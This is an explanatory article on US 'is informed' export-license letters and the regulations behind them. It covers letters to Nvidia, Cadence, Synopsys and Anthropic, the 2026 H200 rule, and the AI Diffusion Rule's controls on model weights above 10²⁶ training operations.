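# "Is Informed" Letters and Export Licenses for AI Models

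## How US export licensing works and what an "is informed" letter does

An "is informed" letter is a notice to one company that it now needs a license to export a named item. It comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls on civilian and dual-use items. Dual-use items are civilian goods, software and technology that also have military applications. The requirement applies as soon as the company receives the letter. BIS does not publish the letter, and other companies that sell similar products may keep shipping them.

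For years BIS used these letters for goods such as chips. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent one to Anthropic about two of its AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The law firm HSF Kramer describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models, meaning the most capable ones. The department withdrew the license requirement on 30 June.

A license requirement obliges exporters to get permission first, so it is less restrictive than a ban. How much less restrictive depends on how BIS treats the applications, and for some kinds of letter BIS presumes it will refuse them.

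### The statute, the regulations and the control list

BIS gets most of its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which the President signed on 13 August 2018 as part of a defense authorization act. BIS sets out the detailed rules in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), parts 730 to 774 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

The rules apply only to items "subject to the EAR", which include nearly everything physically inside the United States, American-made items wherever they are, and some foreign-made items that contain American parts or derive from American technology. The main exclusions are published information and software, and items that another agency controls, such as the weapons on the State Department's Munitions List. Even a box of pencils in a Chicago warehouse is subject to the EAR. Its owner can send it almost anywhere without a license,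 but BIS still has jurisdiction over it, and that jurisdiction allows BIS to require a license for an ordinary product by letter.

Most license requirements start from the Commerce Control List. Each entry on the list has a five-character code called an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In 3A090, the entry for certain advanced AI chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for finished equipment and components. Each entry also gives one or more reasons for control, such as national security or regional stability, which BIS explains in part 742 of the EAR, *Control Policy*. The exporter checks those reasons against a chart of countries to find out whether exporting the item to its destination requires a license. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list, including most consumer goods, are classified as EAR99.

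Under Part 744, by contrast, BIS sets license requirements according to what someone will do with an item or who will receive it. Most of these end-use and end-user controls apply whether or not the item is on the list. *FAQs on export licensing*, a guide on the site of the insurer Steamship Mutual, explains that an exporter therefore has to check the classification, the destination, the end user and the end use. An EAR99 product can need a license because of its end user or end use even if its classification and destination don't require one.

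These end-use controls mostly depend on what the exporter knows. "Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, and BIS can infer it from a company's conscious disregard or willful avoidance of facts. But a company that honestly doesn't know where its product will end up needs no license on that ground. BIS may have intelligence that the exporter lacks, and an "is informed" letter lets it require a license based on its own judgment of the risk instead of the exporter's.

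### What counts as an export

An export is a shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States. A firm in Ohio makes an export when it mails a circuit board to Toronto or emails the design file there. The license requirement does not depend on how the item is sent.

A reexport moves an item subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another, such as when a German distributor sends an American sensor to Turkey. A transfer (in-country) is a change of end user or end use within a single foreign country. If a university in Singapore buys an American server for teaching and later gives it to a local arms manufacturer, American rules can apply to the transfer even though the server never left Singapore.

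A deemed export is a release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Section 734.13(b) of the EAR, quoted in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, treats it as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If an engineer at a chip firm in Texas gives controlled design technology to a colleague who is an Indian citizen on a temporary work visa, the firm has made a deemed export to India. "Release" has its own definition, which becomes important for AI models that people use over the internet.

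The colleague in Texas is a foreign person because she is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident, or a protected person such as a refugee. If she later gets a green card, she will no longer be a foreign person, and her employer can share the technology with her as it would with any American. The term also includes companies and other organizations incorporated abroad.

### The notification clause, phrase by phrase

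The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gets its power to send these letters from short clauses throughout part 744, usually under a heading such as "additional prohibition on persons informed by BIS". The letter to Anthropic cited section 744.22, *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*, which deals with foreign military intelligence. Paragraph (a) of that section prohibits anyone from exporting an item subject to the EAR without a license if they know it is for a military-intelligence end use or end user in certain countries. Paragraph (b) is the notification clause, which allows BIS to send the letters.

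Under the clause, BIS "may inform you" in three ways: individually, by specific notice; by amending the EAR in the *Federal Register*, the US government's daily journal of rules and notices; or by a separate notice published there. Only the first is the private letter. The other two are public and can bind every exporter at once.

BIS may then require a license for "specific" exports, reexports or in-country transfers of "any item" subject to the EAR. "Any item" covers EAR99 items as well as those on the control list. The word "specific" suggests a limit to identifiable transactions, and the dispute over the Anthropic letter is partly about how narrow those transactions must be.

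BIS can impose the requirement when there is an "unacceptable risk" that the item will go, directly or by diversion, to a military-intelligence end user or end use. Section 744.22 does not define unacceptable risk, list factors for judging it, or set a standard of proof. BIS must meet a stricter standard to put a company on the Entity List, its public list of foreign parties subject to special license requirements. It must have reasonable cause, "based on specific and articulable facts", to believe that the company is involved in activities against US interests or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in them. Under section 744.22(b), BIS also does not have to show that the exporter suspected anything, because the notice is meant to impose the requirement whether or not the exporter knew of the risk.

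The risk must still involve a military-intelligence end user or end use tied to Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela or a country in the EAR's country groups E:1 and E:2, which include Cuba, Iran and North Korea. A military-intelligence end user is any intelligence or reconnaissance organization of the armed services or national guard. BIS names some of them, including Russia's GRU and the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department, but for organizations inside the listed countries these names are only examples. A military-intelligence end use means developing, producing, operating, maintaining or repairing munitions and certain other military items, or incorporating something into them, where those items are meant to support such an organization. A GRU analyst's use of an American laptop to read maps would probably fall outside that definition, but the laptop would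 still be covered because it had reached a military-intelligence end user.

Unlike most of its counterparts elsewhere in part 744, the clause does not specify who may give the notice or what must follow a notice by telephone. Under the usual wording in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control Policy* (2024), the full text of part 744 as of March 2024, only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, or someone acting at that official's direction, may give specific notice. If the notice is oral, a written one signed by the Deputy Assistant Secretary must follow within two working days. Two of the newer versions, sections 744.21(b) and 744.23(b), also allow a designee to sign.

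Section 744.22(b) has lacked the wording about the Deputy Assistant Secretary since BIS created the section in January 2021. BIS did so through an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered public comments on it. That rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021), does include the wording in its rewritten clause on the activities of US persons. Whatever the reason for the omission, section 744.22(b) itself does not specify the sender's rank. The letter to Anthropic came from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick.

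### The parallel clauses and where they came from

Nine other sections of part 744 contain the same type of clause. BIS can use each clause only for the risk named in its section.

| Clause | Risk that allows BIS to give notice |
|---|---|
| 744.2(b) | Use in nuclear explosive activities, or in certain other nuclear activities such as reprocessing and enrichment |
| 744.3(b) | Use in rockets or drones with a range of at least 300 km in certain countries, or in rockets or drones that deliver weapons of mass destruction |
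| 744.4(b) | Use in chemical or biological weapons anywhere, or in whole plants for making chemical weapons precursors |
| 744.6(c) | An activity by a US person that could support weapons of mass destruction or foreign military intelligence |
| 744.9(b) | Diversion of certain cameras and related systems to military users, or their unauthorized incorporation into military goods |
| 744.11(c) | Evasion of the Entity List, for example through a front company |
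| 744.17(b) | Diversion of certain microprocessors, or the technology to make them, to military uses or users in certain countries |
| 744.21(b) | Military end uses or end users in or from Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Nicaragua, Russia or Venezuela |
| 744.23(b) | Use in supercomputers, advanced chips or chipmaking in China and certain other countries |

Unlike the other provisions, section 744.6(c) can cover a person's services as well as goods. An American who repairs a foreign-made machine abroad may need a license under it even if they export nothing. The threshold is also lower, because BIS need only conclude that the activity "could involve" support for one of the listed ends.

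The "is informed" letter goes back to the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative, which President George H. W. Bush's administration announced in December 1990. The administration was worried that countries such as Iraq were building chemical weapons and missiles with ordinary industrial equipment that no control list covered. Rules issued in 1991 required exporters to apply for a license for otherwise uncontrolled goods if they knew the goods were for such a program or if the Commerce Department informed them of the risk. The phrase "is informed" dates from these rules, which paired it with "knows".

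When the department rewrote the EAR in 1996, it gathered these controls into part 744. An early text of section 744.1 from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has notification clauses only for nuclear, missile, and chemical and biological activities, and for US persons' support for them. The Entity List followed in February 1997, and BIS describes it as part of its effort to inform the public about entities of concern. The list was, in effect, an "is informed" notice to everyone. A 2001 BIS edition of the rules uses similar wording: "Exporters are hereby informed" that listed entities may not receive items without a license.

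Later clauses extended the same mechanism beyond weapons of mass destruction to conventional armed forces, military intelligence and eventually chipmaking. Before the military-intelligence clause, section 744.21 restricted exports to military users, including intelligence organizations, but for China and Venezuela it covered only listed items. BIS wanted its 2021 rule to require a license for every item subject to the EAR when the recipient was a military-intelligence body. It reasoned that Congress had told the President to control what US persons do for foreign military intelligence services, and that such controls would have limited effect if those services could still buy American goods. The rule originally covered Russia, China, Venezuela and the E:1 and E:2 countries, and amendments in 2021 and 2022 added the rest of the current list.

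This history explains why descriptions of the power differ. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes "is informed" letters as a way to require licenses for activity that may involve weapons of mass destruction. That description fits the clauses of the 1990s but only some of those in place by 2026. The clause that Commerce cited to Anthropic does not mention such weapons.

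### BIS's other letters

BIS writes to companies about risky customers in several ways, and only one of them creates a license requirement. BIS explained the differences in *Guidance to Industry on BIS Actions Identifying Transaction Parties of Diversion Risk* (July 2024), which it wrote mainly to address Russia's purchases through third countries.

The mildest is the "supplier list" letter. BIS sends a company the names of foreign parties that have shipped sensitive goods to places of concern, whether or not the company has dealt with them. In March 2024, for example, it began sending lists of parties that, according to commercial trade data, had been diverting goods to Russia that fell within 50 high-priority product categories. The recipient should closely examine any deal with a listed party, and can go ahead if it finds nothing suspicious.

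In a "red flag" letter, BIS warns a company that one of its customers may already have passed on the type of item the company supplies, in violation of the EAR. In a Project Guardian request, BIS asks a company to watch for a particular buyer or for inquiries about a particular product, to refuse or suspend the order, and to call the local enforcement office. In both cases the company must resolve the suspicion before it ships, for example by finding positive evidence that the customer has stopped the diversion, and it should keep records of how it reached its decision. If it cannot resolve the suspicion, it should drop the deal or apply for a license. If it ships anyway, BIS will treat the earlier warning as an aggravating factor in any enforcement case. BIS counts voluntary help with a Project Guardian request as a mitigating factor, even in an unrelated case.

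With all of these, the recipient still makes the decision, but an "is informed" letter requires the company to apply for a license, however good its evidence that its customer is harmless. The company can include that evidence in its application. According to the guidance, each letter states which items or activities it covers, how BIS will review applications, and how to submit them. BIS treats a breach like a breach of any other license requirement.

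BIS's guidance describes the grounds for a letter more broadly than the regulations do. It lists weapons of mass destruction, military end uses and users, or "other activities contrary to U.S. national security or foreign policy interests". No clause in part 744 is as broad as that last phrase. A lawyer testing a particular letter would start from the clause BIS cited in it.

### Applying for a license, and the penalties for going without

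The recipient applies through BIS's online filing system, at no charge, and describes the item, its classification, quantity and value, the buyer, the end user and the intended use. Under section 744.22, it must also include a standard statement that it is applying because of that section, and disclose everything it knows about the military-intelligence end uses or end users involved. This last requirement makes sense for an exporter that discovered the problem itself, but a company that first heard of the risk from BIS may have nothing to report.

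Under a 1995 executive order, the Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review license applications alongside BIS, and they have 30 days to make a recommendation. When the departments disagree, the case goes up through a series of interagency committees and can in principle reach the President. The rules call for a decision, or referral to the President, within 90 days of the application's registration, but some delays, such as waiting for the applicant to answer questions, don't count toward that limit. If BIS intends to refuse a license, it tells the applicant why and gives it 20 days to reply.

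BIS can send an "is informed" letter without consulting other departments. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who heads BIS, told a House committee that the Anthropic letter had no interagency review and that the law required none. Additions to the Entity List, by contrast, generally need a decision by a committee that includes Commerce, State, Defense and Energy. Other departments therefore might not give a formal view on a letter until its recipient applies for a license.

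BIS reviews applications under section 744.22 with a presumption of denial. The only license exception (a standing permission in the EAR to export without applying) is for certain US government business. Lutnick's letter told Anthropic to apply for an "individually-validated license", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). That is the older name for a license that BIS grants to a particular applicant for particular transactions.

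Lutnick also threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal penalties. Under section 1760 of ECRA, a willful violation carries a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. Civil penalties do not depend on intent. The maximum per violation is $374,474 (the $300,000 set by Congress, as adjusted for inflation in January 2025) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS can also revoke a violator's licenses or bar it from exporting altogether, which may harm a company with customers abroad more than the civil or criminal penalties would.

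### A Monday and a Tuesday

Suppose a firm in Ohio makes vibration sensors for factory machinery. The sensors are not on any control list, so they are EAR99. A distributor in Ontario orders 200 of them every month. On Monday the export manager does the usual checks. EAR99 items need no license for Canada, the distributor is not on any of the government's lists, and nothing in the order looks strange. The manager marks the shipment "No License Required" and sends the first hundred sensors, which cross the border that afternoon.

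In a letter citing section 744.22(b), BIS informs the firm that it needs a license to export these sensors to this distributor because of an unacceptable risk that they will reach the GRU. The sensors are still classified as EAR99 and are still going to Canada, but once the firm receives the letter, it breaks the law if it ships another one to Ontario without a license.

The second hundred sensors are already on a truck an hour from the border when the notice arrives, and the firm has to stop the truck. Section 744.1, the Bureau of Industry and Security's introduction to part 744, provides that goods in transit when the exporter receives such a notice may not continue without a license. This rule doesn't cover Monday's sensors, which left lawfully and arrived before the notice came.

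A competitor in Michigan sells a nearly identical sensor to the same distributor. It has received no letter and knows of no problem, and BIS has published nothing that would alert it to the risk, so it can fill the order that the Ohio firm has just had to suspend. It could no longer do so if it learned enough about the risk to have "knowledge", because the general prohibition in section 744.22(a) would then apply to it directly.

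The Ohio firm files its application on Wednesday and encloses five years of the distributor's sales records, which show only Canadian factories as buyers. The records may persuade the reviewers, but the reviewers start from a presumption of denial and may be relying on intelligence that the firm will never see. If BIS refuses, the firm can look for other customers in Canada, since this letter names only one. BIS could have made the letter broader, as it did when it required Anthropic to get a license for every foreign person, including those inside the United States, "until further notice".

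## Letters to chip and chip-software companies, 2022 to 2025

BIS has sent real letters as narrow as the one to the imaginary sensor firm in Ohio, which named a single customer. In early November 2021 it wrote to Cadence Design Systems, a California company that sells chip-design software, about a Chinese customer called Central South CAD Center. According to a U.S. Department of Justice document, BIS cited section 744.21(b), the clause on military end users. It had concluded there was an unacceptable risk that the center would act as a front for the National University of Defense Technology, a Chinese military university on the Entity List, or help the university get around its license requirement. Cadence had stopped supplying the center more than a year earlier, and it could still sell to its other customers in China.

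From 2022, BIS also used letters to control exports of entire products to entire countries. The public knows about these letters mainly because US-listed companies have to tell investors about events that could seriously hurt their business. The recipients did so in press releases and filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator.

### The A100 and H100 chips, August 2022

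Nvidia designs graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which companies train and run most large AI models. In the summer of 2022 its leading data-center chip was the A100, and it was preparing to launch a faster successor, the H100. On 26 August the government informed Nvidia that, effective immediately, it needed a license to export either chip to China, including Hong Kong, or to Russia. Nvidia disclosed the requirement five days later in an SEC filing, which WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to 'transition' operations out of China* (2022) quotes at length.

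The requirement covered complete systems, such as Nvidia's DGX computers, as well as bare chips. Any future Nvidia chip would also need a license if its peak performance and its speed of communication with other chips both roughly matched or exceeded the A100's. Peak performance is the number of calculations a chip can make per second. Connection speed matters because developers train a large model on thousands of chips that must keep exchanging results. A fast chip with slow connections would need no license under the letter.

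The government told Nvidia it was worried that the chips might reach a "military end use" or "military end user" in China or Russia. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2022) traced the requirement to section 744.21 and noted that BIS rarely used such letters. Nvidia had no customers in Russia, so the requirement affected only its business in China. Its sales forecast at the time included about $400 million in sales to China that it could lose if customers didn't want its other products, or if BIS delayed or refused licenses.

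The letter also restricted Nvidia's own engineering, because the company now needed a license to export technology for developing or supporting the chips. Nvidia warned that it might not finish the H100 on time and might have to move some operations out of China. On 1 September, the day after its disclosure, Nvidia announced that the government had allowed the exports it needed to finish developing the H100, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US Govt Approval for H100 Circuit Exports* (2022). Nvidia could also export what it needed to support American users of the A100 until March 2023, and keep handling orders for both chips through its Hong Kong facility until September 2023.

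The government separately restricted sales by Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), Nvidia's main American rival in GPUs, as McGregor reported in *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales* (2022).

### From the letters to published thresholds

In October 2022, BIS issued a rule that made the two letters redundant. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* describes a set of controls meant to keep Chinese companies from getting the chips that train and run AI models. HSF Kramer dates the rule's publication in the *Federal Register* to 13 October, seven weeks after the notice to Nvidia. The rule applied to every exporter and created 3A090, the control-list entry for advanced AI chips. BIS defined the entry by the two measures it had used in the letter, processing performance and connection speed.

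After that, whether BIS withdrew the letter hardly mattered to Nvidia. Global Trade Alert's *Government restricts the export of NVIDIA chips to China and Russia*, an entry in a database of trade measures, lists the requirement as specific to one firm and gives no revocation date.

Companies can also design around published thresholds. Nvidia made versions of its chips with slower connections, the A800 and H800, and sold them in China. Meanwhile the government kept using direct notices. In July 2023 it informed Nvidia of a further license requirement for some A100 and H100 products going to certain customers and regions, including parts of the Middle East, as Nvidia recalled in its quarterly report of May 2026. Three months later BIS again followed with a published rule, which extended the controls to many more countries, among them Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. BIS also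 dropped connection speed from the definition, which brought the A800 and H800 under control.

BIS had said that this second rule would take effect in November 2023. On 23 October the government told Nvidia that the controls on some of its chips applied immediately, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023). The notice covered the A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S, and any other Nvidia data-center chip with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more. Total processing performance is a chip's speed multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works with. Nvidia therefore lost the few weeks it had left to ship these chips. Its competitors would still have had those weeks unless they received notices too.

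### The H20 chip, April 2025

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, stayed below the October 2023 thresholds. It calculates much more slowly than an H100 but has fast memory and fast connections to other chips. In the *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call* in May 2025, Nvidia told investors that it had sold the H20 with the previous administration's approval and that the chip had been on the market for over a year.

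On 9 April 2025 the government informed Nvidia that it needed a license to export the H20 to China, including Hong Kong and Macau, or to any other country in the EAR's group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. Nvidia also needed a license to supply the H20 anywhere in the world to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in one of those countries. For example, it would need a license to send H20s to a Chinese firm's data center in Malaysia.

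As in 2022, the government added a threshold for other chips. Nvidia would need a license for any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its connection speed or a combination of the two. Memory bandwidth is how fast a chip can read data from its memory, which often limits how quickly it can run a trained model. The H20 was strong on the measures that the published thresholds for AI chips left out, and the letter closed that gap only for Nvidia.

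Nvidia disclosed the requirement on 15 April. This time the government said it was worried that the chips might end up in a supercomputer in China, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia faces $5.5B sales hit from new constraints on H20 chip exports* (2025). That wording matches the clause on supercomputers and advanced chips in section 744.23(b), and BIS can use that clause without showing any military connection.

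Nvidia first expected the license requirement to cost it $5.5 billion. It eventually took a charge of $4.5 billion, about a tenth of its revenue for the quarter, for unsold H20 chips and supplies it had already committed to buy (Nvidia, 2025). It had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter before the notice arrived, and said on the earnings call that it could not complete another $2.5 billion in sales.

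The damage was much greater than in 2022, partly because Nvidia could not redirect the stock. It could sell A100s meant for China to customers elsewhere, but it had designed the H20 for China and told investors that the chip had no other market. The government also gave Nvidia no grace period to sell the chips it had already made.

### Licenses, a share of the revenue and the January 2026 rule

In August 2025, four months after the letter requiring licenses, the government began granting them for certain H20 products and customers in China. Officials said they expected the government to receive 15% or more of the revenue from these sales. The government never published a regulation requiring this, so the arrangement, like the letter, remained informal.

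This brought in little money. Nvidia reported in its annual report of February 2026 that it had earned about $60 million from H20 sales under the licenses, and 15% of that would be $9 million. The Chinese government had publicly questioned whether the H20 contained built-in vulnerabilities, after American legislators proposed requiring chip companies to add certain features to their products. Nvidia denied that it did. By August 2026, Nvidia (2026) was telling investors that Chinese restrictions had left it unable to sell its H20 inventory. Its quarterly report that month still listed the April 2025 license requirement and mentioned no withdrawal of it.

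BIS took a more public approach to the H200, an improved version of the H100. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) describes the final rule that BIS published on 15 January 2026. Exporters still need a license to send certain AI chips to China and Macau, but BIS now considers eligible applications case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them. A chip is eligible if its total processing performance is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X both qualify.

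The exporter must also certify that it meets a list of conditions:

- The chip is already on sale in the United States, and filling the Chinese order will not delay American ones or take factory capacity away from them.
- Total shipments of the chip to China and Macau are no more than 50% of the quantity shipped to American customers for use in the United States. A company that has shipped 100,000 chips at home can send at most 50,000.
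- The chips are not for a military, intelligence or weapons-related use, and the buyer checks its own customers, including those who will use the chips remotely.
- An independent laboratory in the United States has tested each shipment and confirmed that the chips perform as the application describes.

BIS still presumes it will refuse applications to ship the chips to China from third countries. It presumes the same for customers elsewhere with Chinese parent companies, so a Chinese company cannot avoid the conditions by ordering through a subsidiary in Singapore.

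The government also found a more formal way to take a share of the revenue. A day before the rule took effect, the White House announced a 25% tariff on imports of chips with the same performance limits. Nvidia's licenses require H200s bound for China to be inspected in the United States, so the chips incur the tariff when they enter. Morgan Lewis notes that the president linked the tariff to his earlier policy of allowing H200 sales to China in return for 25% of the revenue. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain why the government chose to tax the chips as imports.

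In October 2022, BIS turned the limits in its letter to Nvidia into a rule for everyone. The 2026 rule instead opened a route to China for a chip several times as fast at calculation as the H20, nine months after BIS had stopped H20 sales because of the risk from Chinese supercomputers. Limits on volume and checks on users might reduce that risk, but the reversal also suggests that the government's policy had changed more than the danger had.

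The US government granted licenses for small numbers of H200s from February 2026, but the Chinese government restricted these purchases as well. By late August Nvidia had shipped a small fraction of what its licenses allowed, and these shipments made up less than 1% of its data-center revenue for the quarter. It had also taken a $0.4 billion charge for excess H200 stock and purchase commitments, and had not managed to pass any of the tariff on to customers. In November it forecast $130 billion of revenue for the next quarter and assumed that none would come from data-center computing products in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

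### Chip-design software, May to July 2025

Six weeks after the H20 notice, BIS turned to electronic design automation (EDA) software. Engineers cannot arrange the billions of transistors on a modern chip, or check the design, without it. The three main suppliers are Synopsys and Cadence, both in California, and the German company Siemens.

On 23 May 2025, BIS informed Cadence that it needed a license for EDA software (code 3D991) and technology (code 3E991) whenever a party to the transaction was in China, or was a Chinese military end user anywhere in the world. BIS had determined that these shipments posed an unacceptable risk of diversion to military use, according to Cadence's SEC filing, as quoted by TipRanks. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025) describes it as new for BIS to impose such broad restrictions by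 writing to three companies.

Export lawyers were familiar with these products. Companies could usually sell software under these codes to civilian customers in China without a license, but sending it there was still an export, and BIS had already enforced the rules on that basis. According to a BIS document, the agency found that Cadence's Chinese subsidiary had broken the rules 56 times between about September 2015 and September 2020. The subsidiary had sold or lent design tools to Central South CAD Center, the subject of the 2021 letter, and some of the tools fell under the same two codes.

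The three companies were notified at different times, or at least in different ways. Schnitger Corporation's *US government tells vendors to stop selling EDA in China* (2025) reported Siemens's statement that the government had informed the industry on 23 May. Synopsys received its letter on 29 May. If Synopsys had no earlier notice, for six days Cadence needed a license for sales to China that Synopsys could still make without one.

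The day before its letter arrived, Synopsys published its quarterly results and told analysts that it had heard nothing from BIS, according to Finviz's *Synopsys (SNPS) Halts Guidance After BIS China Export Notice*. China accounted for about 12% of its annual revenue. Synopsys announced the letter the day it arrived and suspended the financial forecasts it had just given investors (Synopsys, 2025). Schnitger Corporation, citing Reuters, noted that Synopsys had also stopped taking new orders in China. Cadence announced its own letter around the same time but kept its forecasts. It called the requirements complex and asked BIS to clarify them.

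BIS withdrew the requirements on 2 July 2025, effective immediately. They had applied to Cadence for 40 days and to Synopsys for 34. Synopsys (2025) announced the withdrawal that day and began restoring access to the products for customers in China. Cadence did the same, according to its filing, as quoted by TipRanks. BIS had not replaced the letters with a published rule or with licenses on particular terms.

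The withdrawal was most likely part of a trade bargain, though neither company gave a reason for it. The United States and China were negotiating over tariffs and China's restrictions on rare earths, metals needed for magnets and electronics. In June they had agreed on a framework under which China would approve rare-earth exports and the United States would lift some of its recent restrictions.

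If that is why BIS withdrew the letters, its May finding is hard to interpret. Perhaps it still thought the software could help China's military but judged access to rare earths more important. Or perhaps the government had wanted something to trade from the start. The notification clause is compatible with either explanation, because BIS "may" require a license when it finds an unacceptable risk and does not have to explain why it later stops requiring one.

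### How specific the letters were

The notification clauses cover only "specific" transactions. The 2021 letter to Cadence clearly meets that requirement, because BIS had examined one customer and found a reason to distrust it. The later letters covered every sale of a product to a country, including sales to customers about whom BIS had made no finding. They fit the requirement poorly if "specific" means particular transactions with particular buyers, but mostly meet it if the exporter only has to be able to tell which transactions need a license.

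A sales manager at Nvidia could tell from the model number and shipping address that an A100 going to Shanghai needed a license, unlike one going to Texas. For a new chip, engineers could measure its performance and compare it with the threshold, although the phrase "roughly equivalent" left some doubt about chips close to it. Cadence staff could check the software's classification code and the parties' locations. They would have had more trouble identifying Chinese military end users outside China, since such customers may hide their connections.

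The letters treated ownership differently. The H20 requirement applied to a Chinese company's subsidiary wherever it was. The EDA requirement depended on location, so it covered an American firm's design office in Shanghai. It might not cover a Chinese-owned office in Singapore unless that office was a military end user or a party in China took part in the deal.

Sales within the United States went on much as before. But the 2022 letter also covered technology for developing and supporting the A100 and H100, and under the deemed-export rule, sharing that technology with a Chinese engineer in one of Nvidia's American offices could count as an export to China. The engineer's nationality mattered only because the letter named China as a destination.

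Nvidia and Cadence took their letters up directly with the government. In 2022 Nvidia asked for exemptions for its own development work and got them within a week, and in 2025 Cadence asked what its letter meant. The letters to chip and software companies therefore led to no court ruling on how many customers BIS can cover in one notice.

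## The published rule on AI model weights, 2025 to 2026

For AI models, BIS started with a published rule, whereas its early chip letters had gone to companies before it published general rules. On 15 January 2025, five days before the Biden administration ended, BIS issued an interim final rule called the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of the rule concerned chips, but it also added the weights of some AI models to the Commerce Control List, under the new code 4E091. BIS never enforced the rule, which stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for 22 months.

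Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model, whose code produces mostly meaningless output without them. BIS chose to control the weights because the other parts of a model are easier to obtain. Developers often publish the basic design, or competitors work it out, but producing the weights of an advanced model takes thousands of chips and several months. Someone who has the weights can also more easily remove the safeguards that stop a model from helping with, for example, a biological weapon. Because a thief can copy weights and send them anywhere instantly, BIS thought that even one leak could be permanent.

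A country that could not get the weights of an American model might train its own, so BIS also required a license to export advanced AI chips to any country. For most countries, it planned to refuse licenses once it had approved computing power equal to about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips through 2027. The cap did not apply to small orders or approved data-center operators.

### The threshold of 10²⁶ operations

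ECCN 4E091 covered a model only if its developer had used at least 10²⁶ computational operations to train it. BIS used this number as a proxy for what a model can do, since models generally improve with more training computation. It said it would consider better measures if they became available.

The usual way to estimate the number of operations is to multiply 6 by the number of parameters and by the number of training tokens. Parameters are the learned numbers themselves, and tokens are the short pieces of text, often a word or part of one, that the model learns from. The 6 is there because a computer does about two operations per parameter to process each token, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens therefore needs

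6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations,

which is 20% above the threshold. With 15 trillion tokens the same model would need 9 × 10²⁵ and fall just below it. But BIS also counted later training, such as fine-tuning, in which a developer adjusts a finished model for particular tasks. If the developer spent another 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations on fine-tuning, the total would reach 1.05 × 10²⁶ and the model would need a license after all.

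A model's size alone doesn't determine whether its training exceeds the threshold, because in many large models each token passes through only some of the parameters, and only those count in the estimate. If the trillion-parameter model used 100 billion parameters for each token, training it on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, about an eighth of the threshold.

BIS set the threshold near the limit of what developers had achieved. The weights of smaller models were already on computers around the world, and foreign developers offered similar models, so BIS thought controlling those weights would be useless. According to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), BIS believed that no existing model met the criteria but that the most advanced ones soon might.

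### Open models and the closed models they overtook

The control applied only to closed-weight models, whose developers have not published the weights. Published information is generally outside the EAR. BIS also judged that the benefits of open-weight models outweighed the risks "for now", citing their use by small companies and independent researchers for translation, safety research and defense against cyberattacks. At the time, it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

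A company could also train an open model further and keep the result private without coming under 4E091, as long as the extra training stayed within a limit. The limit was 2 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the computation needed to train a model as capable as the best open one, whichever was higher.

BIS used the same reference amount to exempt weaker closed models. If matching the best open model on widely used benchmarks would take 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would need no license, even though that is twice the threshold. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal the weaker model when they could download the stronger one. Exporters could classify their own models or ask BIS to classify them with technical opinions from the government's AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy.

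The control would therefore cover only closed models more capable than the best open ones, and a developer in any country could narrow it by publishing a stronger open model. This was consistent with BIS's reasoning, but it also meant that BIS could not keep controlling a dangerous capability once somebody had published a model that had it.

### Who could receive the weights

Sending covered weights to any country required a license unless an exception applied. The only exception for weights favored companies from the United States and 18 other countries and territories. Twelve of the 18 were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Sweden, Norway, Denmark and Finland. The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. BIS chose places that had measures against diversion and whose companies were likely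 to use advanced models in ways that served common interests.

The exception depended on where a company and its ultimate parent had their headquarters. An American developer could store its weights in its own data center in Brazil without a license if the data center met security conditions. It could not do the same in China or any other country under a US arms embargo. A Brazilian company could not use the exception, even through a subsidiary in Germany. It needed a license, and BIS would start from a presumption of denial. The regulatory text, which AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* reproduces, limits this presumption to end users with headquarters or parents outside the favored countries, although BIS wrote in one passage of its explanation that the presumption would apply to every application for model weights.

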